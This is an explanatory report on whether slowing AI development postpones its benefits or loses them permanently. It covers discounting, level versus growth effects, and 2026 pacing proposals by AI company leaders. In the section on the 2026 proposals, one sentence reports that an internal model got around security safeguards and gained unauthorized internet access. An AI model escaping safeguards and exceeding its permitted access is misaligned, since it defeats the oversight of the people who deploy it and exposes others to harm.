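# Whether slowing AI postpones its benefits or loses them for good

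## What it means to postpone a benefit and what it means to lose it

Slowing the development of artificial intelligence means going without whatever good AI would have done in the meantime. To estimate how much good that is, economists and philosophers compare what people get if development runs at its ordinary speed with what they get if it runs slower. The estimate can change tenfold or more depending on whether the benefits come later or people end up with less than they would otherwise ever have had, a question that has little to do with AI as such.

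If a medical treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, and a hold-up means that doctors start using it in January 2031 instead of January 2030, then 10,000 people die in 2030 whom it would have saved. "The treatment came a year late" and "the delay led to 10,000 deaths" are both accurate descriptions, though the first sounds much less serious. From 2031 onwards, the number of deaths each year is the same as it would have been without the delay, but the running total of lives saved is 10,000 lower, and it is still 10,000 lower in 2050.

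Whether the total number of people saved recovers from a one-year delay depends on why the treatment stops saving people. If the disease dies out at the end of 2059 for unrelated reasons, doctors use the treatment for 29 years instead of 30, and it saves 290,000 people instead of 300,000. If instead the germ becomes resistant after 30 years of use, whenever that use began, the treatment saves 300,000 people either way. With the delay, the 10,000 patients of 2030 die, but 10,000 patients of 2060 live who would otherwise have had a resistant infection.

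Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lost his father to a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later. He recounts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that also calls for slowing AI down.

### Benefit stream, baseline and present value

A *benefit stream* is the extra welfare or income that AI brings each year, compared with a world without that AI. For the treatment, it is 10,000 lives a year. The *baseline* is the path the world would follow without the slowdown, which is easy to confuse with the present. If AI development slows, the harm in 2035 is the difference between how well off people are that year and how well off they would otherwise have been. People probably won't notice this harm if they are still better off than people were in 2026.

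In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the value of humanity at each moment as the height of a curve, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A delay shifts the curve to the right, and the value lost is the area between the old curve and the new one. The shift leaves a gap at the left, which Ord fills with a flat line at today's level to represent people living roughly as they do now during the delay.

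Adding up benefits from different years requires deciding how much the date matters. *Discounting* means counting later benefits for less than earlier ones, and the *discount rate* (r) is the yearly rate at which their value shrinks. At 3 percent, 100 dollars due in ten years is worth about 74 dollars today, because 74 dollars invested at 3 percent grows to about 100 in that time. The *present value* (V) of a stream of benefits is the sum of every year's benefits after discounting. If a benefit of fixed worth arrives a year late, it loses about r times its worth, or 3 percent in this example. This loss is its *time value*.

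Discounting money is easy to defend. Ord gives two reasons: a person who has money sooner can invest it, and people who receive money later will probably be richer, so each dollar does less for them. Neither reason applies to welfare itself. Valuing a life saved in 2060 less than one saved in 2030 purely because of the date is called *pure time preference*, and Ord, like most moral philosophers, sets it at zero. In the case of the resistant germ, the 10,000 deaths in 2030 and the 10,000 rescues in 2060 cancel exactly only if the discount rate is zero.

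### A change in level and a change in growth

Because income grows from year to year, it is easy to confuse ending up behind with falling further behind. The economist Matt Clancy gives an example in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*. Income per person in the United States is about 90,000 dollars and grows by about 2 percent a year. If it grew by 2.1 percent for one year and then returned to 2 percent, the average American would have an extra 90 dollars in the first year. Americans would stay 0.1 percent richer than they would otherwise have been, even after growth slowed again, because later technology would build on a slightly more advanced base. Clancy compares them to a runner who sprints briefly and then resumes the old pace, but stays ahead of where a steady run would have put him.

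That is a change in *level*. A change in *growth rate* would mean growth of 2.1 percent every year from then on. After thirty years, Americans would be 3 percent richer than on the old path, and after a century 10 percent richer, with the gap still widening. Many of the best-known claims about progress are based on small differences in growth rates. Clancy quotes Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who launched the progress studies movement, as saying that children reach adulthood 35 percent better off than their parents at 1 percent annual growth, and about two and a half times as well off at 3 percent.

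A temporary slowdown in AI usually leaves the economy behind by a fixed percentage, even if AI raises the growth rate. Suppose AI lifts growth from 2 percent to 4 percent but arrives a year late. The economy grows at 2 percent for one more year and at 4 percent from then on, so it stays about 2 percent smaller than it would have been without the delay. Anyone who argues that a one-year delay compounds into an ever-larger percentage loss has probably confused a lower level of output with a lower growth rate.

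A lead in economic output can also be measured in time. An economy growing at 2 percent a year takes about eighteen days to grow by 0.1 percent, so the Americans in Clancy's example are about eighteen days ahead of where they would otherwise be. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) applies the same idea to a full year. In its example, a burst of faster progress puts science, technology, the economy and social norms a year ahead, and they stay a year ahead after the burst ends.

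Ord uses "slow-down" to mean a permanent reduction in pace, in which everything takes, say, 1 percent longer, so that what would have taken 100 years takes 101 and what would have taken 1,000 takes 1,010. In his terms, a temporary slowdown is a delay. Ord also doubts that many inventions permanently change the pace of history, because someone else would usually have made them before long. Farming, for example, arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so it would still have come if one of those peoples had never taken it up.

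### Four paths after a delay

Suppose the treatment spreads gradually. Without a delay, it saves 10,000 people in 2030, 20,000 in 2031, and so on up to 100,000 in 2039 and every year after. A one-year delay can turn out in very different ways.

*Pure postponement* means that the whole benefit stream starts T years later and is otherwise unchanged. Here T is one, so each year's figure equals the baseline's figure from the year before. On a graph, the same curve moves one year to the right.

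*Catch-up* means that the gap left by the delay shrinks at a rate c per year. The curve starts later than the baseline, but climbs more steeply and approaches it. There is some reason to expect catch-up when a delay affects only one field. Forethought notes that slower fields may hold back a field that advances alone. By the same reasoning, if one field falls behind, the others may already have produced much of what it needs.

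*Permanent level loss* means that benefits stay below the baseline forever, by a fixed amount or share, when the two are compared on the same date. In the treatment example, this could happen if some clinics gave up waiting and closed, and nobody replaced them.

A *forgone stream* never arrives at all. The curve stays flat on the floor while the baseline climbs away from it.

The table shows the number of lives saved per year on each path, assuming that the gap halves every year with catch-up and stays at 10,000 lives a year with a level loss.

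| Year | Baseline | Pure postponement | Catch-up | Permanent level loss | Forgone stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2031 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2032 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 27,500 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 2039 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 99,980 | 90,000 | 0 |
| 2040 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 99,990 | 90,000 | 0 |
| 2060 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
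| Shortfall to the end of 2060 | – | 100,000 | 20,000 | 310,000 | 2,650,000 |

In this example, pure postponement means 100,000 fewer lives saved, although the treatment would have saved only 10,000 in the year it missed. Every stage of the climb comes a year late, so the delay removes a year at the full rate. Ord reaches the same result for humanity as a whole. If humanity's end date stays fixed, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at the present level with a year at the final level, and a delay does the reverse.

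Until 2039, pure postponement and permanent level loss give identical figures, so nobody watching the statistics during those ten years could tell which path the world was on. The figures diverge only when the baseline stops rising. From then on, no more lives are lost to postponement, while another 10,000 are lost every year to the permanent level loss. By the end of 2129, the level loss would total a million lives, ten times as many as the postponement. Ord makes the general point that the value of a permanent rise in level grows in proportion to how long humanity lasts, whereas the value of bringing progress forward grows only in so far as a longer future reaches greater heights.

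If the baseline never stops rising, postponement and permanent loss may never be distinguishable. A stream of benefits that grows by 2 percent a year forever but starts a year late is about 2 percent below the baseline at every later date, so "a year late" and "2 percent down for good" describe the same path. Clancy's runner is an example. Someone who reports a permanent loss may therefore be describing only a postponement, and it helps to ask what they expect to happen once growth levels off.

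### The argument of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Amodei asked for a slower pace of improvement in AI models, but said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that development needs to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman wrote that safety measures have "significant costs" and that pacing would be "well worth this cost". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports both his remarks and the opposition of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. President Trump also rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, as EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reports.

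Critics answered that sick people would die waiting for cures that AI could have found, and that delay would cost trillions of dollars. Estimates can easily reach that size. Clancy values his single year of slightly faster growth at 1.2 trillion dollars for the United States alone. The economist Justin Wolfers (2026) argued in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* that the trillions investors have put into AI amount to a year or two of economic growth. He considered this small beside what AI might bring or destroy, which he would measure in quadrillions or quintillions. This is a fair reply to anyone worried about investors, but a weaker one to critics worried about cures, since Wolfers counts longer and healthier lives among the benefits in the larger sum.

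Some of the sharpest disagreement is about whether a delay would postpone AI's benefits or lose them. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on heavy investment, that a pause would probably end it, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might then never come. Its benefits would then be a forgone stream. The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of stopping for an extremely long time is low, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. On that view, the benefits would probably be postponed, though perhaps for a long time. In the invented figures above, the difference between losing the benefits and postponing them is the difference between 2,650,000 lives and 100,000. The two writers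 could disagree by that much even if they agreed on everything the treatment does.

They would also need to agree on how long the delay lasts. Amodei's year or two is at the short end. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. In the essay Lifland was replying to, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

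### The order of the steps

Putting a price on a year of delay, or judging a price that someone else has put on it, is easier if the slowdown binds every developer. That assumption sets aside the worry about China and leaves only the timing and the size of the benefits. The work then goes in this order:

1. State what the slowdown slows, and which benefits have to wait for it.
2. Choose how the benefits return: by pure postponement, with catch-up, at a permanently lower level, or never.
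3. Choose the discount rate. At a rate of zero, much turns on whether humanity's future has a *fixed end date*, set by the calendar like the disease that died out by itself, or a *moving end date*, which shifts with the pace of progress like the resistance of the germ.
4. Count the people who die before the benefits arrive. They weigh most on a *person-affecting view*, which counts only what happens to people who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen.
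5. Judge whether the loss is permanent, which means asking both whether the world makes up lost ground and whether a pause might never end.
6. Compare the cost with the risk that the delay removes.

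## Stating what is slowed and which benefits must wait

A proposal to slow AI usually specifies a wait, such as 90 days between finishing a model and using it. The harm from the slowdown depends on T, the delay in the benefits themselves, which can be much longer or shorter than the wait. To estimate T, we need to know when stronger models would arrive under the proposal and which benefits depend on them.

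### The proposals of 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier", the frontier being the most capable models of the day. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. This definition suits this report because it concerns when a capability arrives, regardless of what a company does or stops doing in the meantime.

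In his September essay, Amodei hoped the slowdown would provide an extra year or two, but he set no fixed length. He asked first for outside evaluators inside each company, then for common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally for coordination with authoritarian governments. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in the same month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

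On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. It has also delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

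ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His reason concerns the ground Anthropic loses to its rivals, which it would not lose if the slowdown bound every developer.

Others want to go much further. Lifland's "many years of slowdown" is the view of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works. The group's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

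### From a wait to a later model

A 60-day wait could delay superintelligence by about four months, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The delay is longer than 60 days because the wait applies again to each new model, and each model helps to build the next. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

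Postponing a single training run has a much smaller effect, because the company's researchers keep working and most of the progress continues. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the figure is slightly too low.

A third kind of proposal limits how companies use their computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share used to make models more capable and moving the rest to customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the runaway phase of AI improving AI, by a year.

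| Restriction | Length or size | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of each new model in AI research | 14 days | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Same | 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Same | 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Same | 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
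| Same | 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Same | 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Later pretraining of one model | 6 weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| Cap on computing power for improving models | 15 percent | Intelligence explosion | 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

All these estimates come from people at the AI Futures Project or from people using its model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also stresses that his figures for the waiting period are medians of wide distributions. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means that the number of days in a proposal is a poor guide to the delay it would cause, since fourteen days applied to every model could cause a longer delay than six weeks applied once.

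The effect of a wait also depends on whom it stops from using the model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) notes that a wait can block release to the public, use inside the company, or the training of later versions. Amodei's 14-day commitment covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes this wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and dismisses the offer as hopelessly inadequate. The wording would not stop a hospital from using the model on the first day. Even a 90-day rule of this kind need not delay the benefits of the model it applies to, but it would delay the benefits of models several generations later, possibly by more than 90 days.

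By contrast, a pause in general release makes customers wait from the start, even if the company keeps using the model for its own research. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, so its customers may be waiting for reasons unrelated to the 14 days.

### Three groups of benefits

A frontier pause leaves the models already released available, and companies are still learning what to do with them. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in his slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. If AI spreads at a similar speed, today's models will keep producing gains for many years.

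A pause could even bring some of these gains forward. A robot maker has less reason to put off mass production if next year's AI won't be much better than this year's. Larsen and Dean's plan would also free up computing power for customers. In their illustration, the share of a company's computing power that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

**Benefits that need stronger models.** Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If that takes models well beyond today's, a slowdown would delay those cures for as long as it holds back the models. The same goes for automating most office work, and for anything else that current systems do too unreliably to be worth paying for.

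Trials, construction or regulation hold up some benefits of AI. Jones calls such obstacles *weak links*, because the slowest step limits the whole process. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than one did in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. In the working paper of the same title, Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

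A frontier pause can delay the benefits in this third group even though they were going to be slow anyway. This happens when the slow step can't start until the model exists. Suppose a stronger model designs a drug in 2028 and the trials take seven years. Patients get the drug in 2035, or in 2036 if the model comes a year late. A slow step that runs alongside the model's development absorbs the delay instead. If a factory run by AI needs a power line that engineers will finish in 2032 whatever happens to AI, it makes no difference to the factory whether the model is ready in 2028 or 2029.

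### How much growth, and when

Estimates of AI's effect on growth differ so much that how much income a delay would forgo depends more on the estimate used than on most details of the proposals. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. In the main simulation Jones presents, from work with the economist Christopher Tonetti, growth eventually takes off, but slowly, with AI and other automation leaving income 4 percent above that trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060.

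Jones and Tonetti also simulate a much faster case, with growth reaching 13 percent a year by 2040. A 2026 reply to Jones, *weak links and limits to economic growth*, forecasts at least 30 percent by then, mainly on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth.

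If the whole acceleration came a year late, income on Jones's main path would be a little under 1 percent lower than otherwise on any given date between 2040 and 2060. If growth would otherwise have reached 13 percent, one more year at 2 percent would leave income about 10 percent lower. If it would have reached 30 percent, income would be more than 20 percent lower. People who agree on how a pause affects AI could therefore still differ thirtyfold on how much it lowers income, depending on the growth they expect.

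The 4 percent figure measures the future against the old trend rather than against a world without AI. Jones raises the possibility that inventions such as electricity and the internet kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same for a while. In that case, AI could be doing a great deal of good while growth stayed at 2 percent, and its benefits would be larger than the rise above trend. The figures also leave out most of the value of better health, which may matter more than income.

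### Pausing electricity in 1880

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economic growth, thinks that advocates of a pause underestimate what they would be stopping. They often say they favor technology in general and make a single exception for AI. Barnett replies that AI able to substitute for human labor would raise growth rates tenfold or more, according to simple growth models. He argues that it would then be the source of nearly all innovation, so stopping AI would mean stopping technology. He compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, when electricity was also just one technology among many.

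The comparison fits the first group of benefits badly. In 1880 Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting had just begun, and almost no electrical equipment was in use, so there was little whose benefits could keep spreading. A frontier pause in 2026 is more like a ban on better generators after cities have begun to put up power lines. Under such a ban, factories could still install motors, which produced many of the gains from electricity.

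People disagree about how far today's AI could go without further advances. One reader told Barnett that growth would rise comfortably above 5 percent a year even if AI's general intelligence stayed at its 2027 level, because companies would adapt it to robots. Barnett was very skeptical. He also pointed out that many advocates of a pause want to limit the supply of AI chips, which would make chips more expensive for robotics companies too. This is a good objection to that kind of pause, because a limit on chips could hold back the first group of benefits along with the second. Larsen and Dean's reallocation would probably do the opposite.

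Barnett's case is strongest for the second group. If growth depends on machines that can do nearly everything people do, and today's models can't, then most of the eventual gains require stronger models. For the third group, much depends on how severely Jones's weak links limit growth. If they limit it as much as Jones thinks, it will be decades before AI drives most growth, and Barnett's description fits the late 21st century better than the 2030s.

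The comparison also equates a pause with a permanent stop. Giving up electricity in 1880 would have made the world far poorer by 1930, but pausing work on it for one year would have left the world of 1930 with roughly the electricity of 1929, unless the pause had somehow become permanent.

### A one-year pause in numbers

In this example, all the figures are invented. Suppose AI would bring gains of 10 trillion dollars over the next ten years, but governments stop every developer from training stronger models for a year, and those models arrive exactly a year late. Suppose existing models account for 60 percent of the gains and stronger models for the other 4 trillion dollars. Of that 4 trillion, 1 trillion depends on power lines and factories that won't be ready until after the delayed models arrive. Without the pause, the other 3 trillion would have come in evenly, at 0.3 trillion a year.

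| Source of the gains | Gains over ten years | Delay | Loss within the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | $6 trillion | None | 0 |
| Stronger models, once power lines and factories are ready | $1 trillion | None | 0 |
| Stronger models, with nothing else in the way | $3 trillion | One year | $0.3 trillion |
| Total | $10 trillion | – | $0.3 trillion |

A frontier pause delays only the benefits of new frontier models, because people can keep using the models they already have. People often count all of AI's benefits as lost. Saying that the pause "costs us the 10 trillion dollars AI would bring" overstates the loss more than thirtyfold. A subtler mistake is to count one year of all AI's benefits, or 1 trillion dollars, which includes the benefits of existing models and still overstates the loss more than threefold.

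The result depends on the assumption that gains arrive evenly. If yearly gains rose by the same amount each year and totaled 3 trillion dollars over the decade, the tenth year would bring about 0.55 trillion, and a one-year delay would push that amount out of the decade. If the gains doubled every year, the tenth year would bring about half of the total, so the delay would push out about 1.5 trillion. This supports Barnett better than the electricity comparison does, because it shows a high cost for even a short pause and doesn't treat the pause as permanent.

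The 60 percent figure for a one-year pause also can't simply be applied to a ten-year one. Over ten years without stronger models, companies would run out of new uses for the old ones, and more and more of the missing gains would require stronger models.

The later calculations use the part of the benefit stream that is delayed and the length of the delay, T. In the example these are 3 trillion dollars and one year. The delayed part excludes gains from existing models, unless the slowdown also restricts their use or the chips they run on. It also excludes gains that would have waited just as long for a power line, and market share that one company loses to another, because customers can get the same benefit from either company.

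## Pricing a year of delay under each pattern

The cost of a delay is the present value of the benefits people would have had without it, minus the present value of the benefits they get with it. Both values include only the benefits that the slowdown holds back, so the remaining step is to work out how the two sets of benefits differ in each year.

### When the whole stream moves

B(t) is the yearly benefit t years after benefits would have begun without the slowdown. Discounting multiplies a benefit t years away by e^(−rt). This is the continuous form of ordinary discounting and gives almost the same results. With either form, a benefit one year away keeps about 97 percent of its value when r is 3 percent. The present value V is the sum of e^(−rt)B(t) over all years.

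Under pure postponement, every benefit arrives T years late, so every term in the sum picks up an extra factor of e^(−rT). Because the factor is the same for all of them, it comes outside the sum, and the delayed stream is worth e^(−rT)V. The loss is therefore

V − e^(−rT)V = (1 − e^(−rT))V.

For short delays, the loss is close to rTV. When r is 3 percent, the loss from a one-year delay is 2.96 percent of V, and rTV gives 3 percent.

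The shortcut overstates the cost of long delays. A ten-year delay, as in the AI 2040 scenario, costs 26 percent of V at a 3 percent discount rate, where the shortcut gives 30. At 7 percent it costs 50 percent of V, where the shortcut gives 70. Each extra year of delay adds less to the cost than the year before, because it lies further in the future. As the delay gets longer, the cost approaches V, the cost of never getting the benefits. At 3 percent, a 23-year delay costs half of V and a 50-year delay costs 78 percent, so the difference between a very long pause and a permanent one is fairly modest at that rate.

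### A flat stream that never ends

Suppose the delayed benefits would be worth b = 1 trillion dollars a year forever. A fund that earns 3 percent needs 33.3 trillion dollars to pay out 1 trillion a year without running down, so 33.3 trillion is what the stream is worth. In general,

V = b/r.

A year's delay costs about r times V, and r × b/r = b. The discount rate has almost disappeared from the answer. At 2 percent the stream is worth 50 trillion dollars, and 2 percent of that is 1 trillion. At 7 percent it is worth 14.3 trillion, and 7 percent of that is also 1 trillion. (The exact formula gives slightly less than b, because even the first year's benefits would have arrived over the course of the year and need a little discounting.)

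A flat stream of benefits that starts a year late matches the baseline in every year except the first, so the delay loses the first year's trillion dollars. A year's return on the whole stream, which is worth 33 trillion, is the same trillion measured another way. Adding the two figures counts the loss twice.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) applies the same formula to deciding when to release an AI model for anyone to download. Benefits flow at one rate before the release and at another afterwards, so the loss from waiting depends on the difference between the two rates. If a restricted group can use the model in the meantime, their benefits don't count as lost. The paper then subtracts a further amount for each year of delay. That is reasonable if the amount covers some other harm, such as a developer's lost position in the market. If it covers the benefits that users miss while they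 wait, it counts them twice, because they are already in the formula.

### Streams that end and streams that grow

One year's benefits are a good estimate of the loss from a year's delay only if the benefits would continue at a constant rate forever. The loss can be much smaller if the benefits come once or for a limited time.

A single payment of 1 trillion dollars that arrives a year late loses only its time value, about 30 billion dollars at a 3 percent discount rate. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), which compares waiting decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, gives the general rule that the value of a single reward changes at the reward's growth rate minus the discount rate. If the payment grew by 2 percent a year while people waited, its value would fall by only 1 percent a year.

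A stream of benefits that lasts for a limited time falls between a single payment and an endless stream. If the germ becomes resistant, this time after twenty years of treatment, and the benefits are 1 trillion dollars a year, then at a 3 percent discount rate they are worth b(1 − e^(−20r))/r, or 15.0 trillion dollars. A year's delay postpones all twenty years of benefits and costs 0.44 trillion. People miss the first year but gain an extra one at the end, so they lose only the difference in present value between a year of treatment now and one twenty years later.

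If r reflects only pure time preference, the whole 0.44 trillion comes from preferring to have the same benefits sooner. Forethought notes that under such a preference, the case for faster progress becomes a case for getting good things sooner, even if there are fewer of them.

If the disease instead dies out by itself twenty years after the treatment was due, no extra year at the end makes up for the lost one, and the delay costs 0.99 trillion dollars, more than twice as much. An estimate based on "twenty years of benefits" could be wrong by the same factor if it doesn't specify whether the years are counted from when the treatment was due or from when it arrives.

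Growth pushes the cost up. If benefits start at b and grow at a rate g, the benefits in year t are b times e^(gt), and discounting multiplies them by e^(−rt). The stream is worth as much as a flat one discounted at r − g:

V = b/(r − g).

A year's delay still costs a share r of V, but that share now comes to about rb/(r − g). With growth of 2 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, V is 100 trillion dollars and the delay costs about 3 trillion, three times the first year's benefits. At a discount rate of 7 percent, V is 20 trillion and the delay costs about 1.4 trillion.

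If benefits grow as fast as the discount rate or faster, later years never become negligible and V has no limit. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, keep V finite by assuming that the discount rate is higher than the growth rate of the technology they study. The assumption is convenient, but it isn't evidence that AI's benefits will grow more slowly than the discount rate.

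### The first year's benefits and the cost of running a year behind

The extra cost for a growing stream is easiest to see year by year. These are the first four years of a stream that starts at 1 trillion dollars and grows by 2 percent a year, in billions of dollars before discounting:

| Year | Baseline | One year late | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000.0 | 0 | 1,000.0 |
| 2 | 1,020.0 | 1,000.0 | 20.0 |
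| 3 | 1,040.4 | 1,020.0 | 20.4 |
| 4 | 1,061.2 | 1,040.4 | 20.8 |

In the first year, people miss all of the benefits. In every later year they have what they would otherwise have had the year before, so they miss one year's growth. Add up the discounted shortfalls and the cost of the delay is the first year's benefits plus the present value of all later growth. Since the cost of a year's delay is also about rV, the two must be equal:

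rV = B(0) + the present value of all later growth in B.

Integrating V by parts leads to the same result. It gives B(0)/r plus 1/r times the discounted sum of B′(t), the speed at which benefits are rising at time t. Multiplying by r gives the identity. The identity is exact for rV, but it is off by one to four percent for an actual one-year delay at the rates used here, because rV is an approximation.

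The earlier results are special cases. A flat stream has no later growth, so a delay costs b. If the stream grows at g, the later growth is worth gb/(r − g). In the 3 percent example, that is 2 trillion dollars, and adding the first year's 1 trillion gives a total cost of 3 trillion. For the twenty-year treatment, annual benefits drop by 1 trillion dollars after twenty years, which counts as negative growth. That drop is worth minus 0.55 trillion today, so the delay costs 0.45 trillion (0.44 with the exact formula).

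Investors calculate the return on a share in much the same way, by adding its dividend to the rise in its price. Acemoglu and Lensman use an equation of this form to value a technology. The yearly return on the whole stream of benefits equals the current benefits plus the increase in the stream's value. For example, a stream worth 100 trillion dollars at 3 percent returns 3 trillion a year, of which 1 trillion comes as benefits and 2 trillion as a rise in value. Delaying the technology by a year loses that whole return, including the rise in value, which nobody could have spent yet.

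The identity also shows why a low discount rate can give alarming results when benefits are growing. When the discount rate and the growth rate are both 2 percent, each year of growth adds 0.02 trillion dollars to the cost of a one-year delay, so the cost has no limit if growth continues forever. If growth stops after 50 years and benefits then stay level, the cost is about 2 trillion. At a 3 percent discount rate, the cost is 3 trillion if growth continues forever and 1.8 trillion if it stops after 50 years.

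The 3 trillion figure depends heavily on the distant future. In that example, benefits more than a century away make up 37 percent of V, compared with 5 percent for a flat stream at the same discount rate. Forethought compares the assumption of an endless future to a Ponzi scheme, because moving progress forward gives each year benefits that would have come in the next, and there is no final year to bear the loss.

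The second part of the identity applies only to growth that the delay holds back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves over time whether or not anyone has adopted it. A firm that adopts it a year late therefore gets the same quality from then on as a firm that adopted it on time. It loses only the benefits of the year it missed, which is about a share r − g of V, compared with a share r under pure postponement.

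One of their numerical examples has a discount rate of 4 percent and a technology that improves by 3.8 percent a year. At those rates, delaying adoption by a year loses about one year's benefits. Delaying the technology itself by a year loses about twenty times as much, because every later improvement also comes a year late.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that as a technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, the loss from a short delay in adoption shrinks relative to the total value at stake. In their model, this is one of two reasons why faster growth can justify slower adoption; the other is that misuse of the technology does more damage. The finding doesn't show that a pause in AI training would lose little, because it assumes the technology keeps improving during the delay. That assumption fits a pause in which developers may keep improving a model but not release it. If nobody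 may train a stronger model, the improvements are delayed too, and faster growth increases the loss.

Most real cases mix the two kinds of growth. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips between research to make AI more capable, safety research and paying customers. The number of chips grows however the laboratory uses them, so a delay doesn't hold back that growth. But customers get better models only as the capability research advances, and once that research is finished, they may also get the chips it used.

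Customers lose little from a slowdown in capability research if the chips freed when the research finishes are unsuitable for serving them, and much more if they can use those chips at once. In Gan's baseline, a gradual handover makes an early finish more valuable, because the whole expansion in service starts from the finishing date and so comes later with every month of delay.

### Losses that last and gaps that close

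If the benefits never arrive, the loss is V. For a flat stream, V is b/r, while the loss from a year's delay is b. The permanent loss is therefore about 1/r times as large, or 50 times at a discount rate of 2 percent, 33 times at 3 percent and 14 times at 7 percent.

Suppose instead that the benefits start on time but stay a share s below the baseline forever. With a flat stream, people are sb short every year, and the present value of that shortfall is

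sb/r.

Permanently losing a share s of the benefits costs as much as a year's delay when s equals the discount rate r. At a rate of 3 percent, a lasting loss of 3 percent of the benefits costs as much as going without all of them for one year. For a benefit stream of any shape, a lasting loss costs sV and a year's postponement costs about rV, where V is the stream's present value.

At ordinary discount rates, a one-year pause that also left a flat stream of benefits 1 percent lower for good would lose about a third more value than the pause alone. It is therefore a mistake to worry about the lost year and treat a permanent loss of a few percent as a detail, as people tend to do. Even a small s deserves attention, especially from someone with a low discount rate. Evidence on how large s is likely to be comes later.

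Many gaps close, at least partly. Ord represents this with a decay curve, which starts at 1 and falls as an effect fades. The simplest such curve falls at a constant rate c. If people are ℓ dollars a year short at first, they are ℓe^(−ct) short after t years. Discounting multiplies this by e^(−rt), so the gap shrinks in present value at a combined rate of r + c, and the total cost is

ℓ/(r + c).

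Catching up has the same effect on the cost as raising the discount rate on the gap. Suppose a pause leaves benefits 100 billion dollars a year below the baseline:

| What happens to the gap | c | Cost at 3 percent | Cost at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never closes | 0 | $3.3 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Halves every ten years | 0.07 | $1.0 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| Halves every year | 0.69 | $0.14 trillion | $0.13 trillion |

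The discount rate matters a great deal if the gap left by a delay never closes, but hardly at all if it closes quickly. Two people who can't agree on a rate might do better to first discuss whether they expect the world to catch up.

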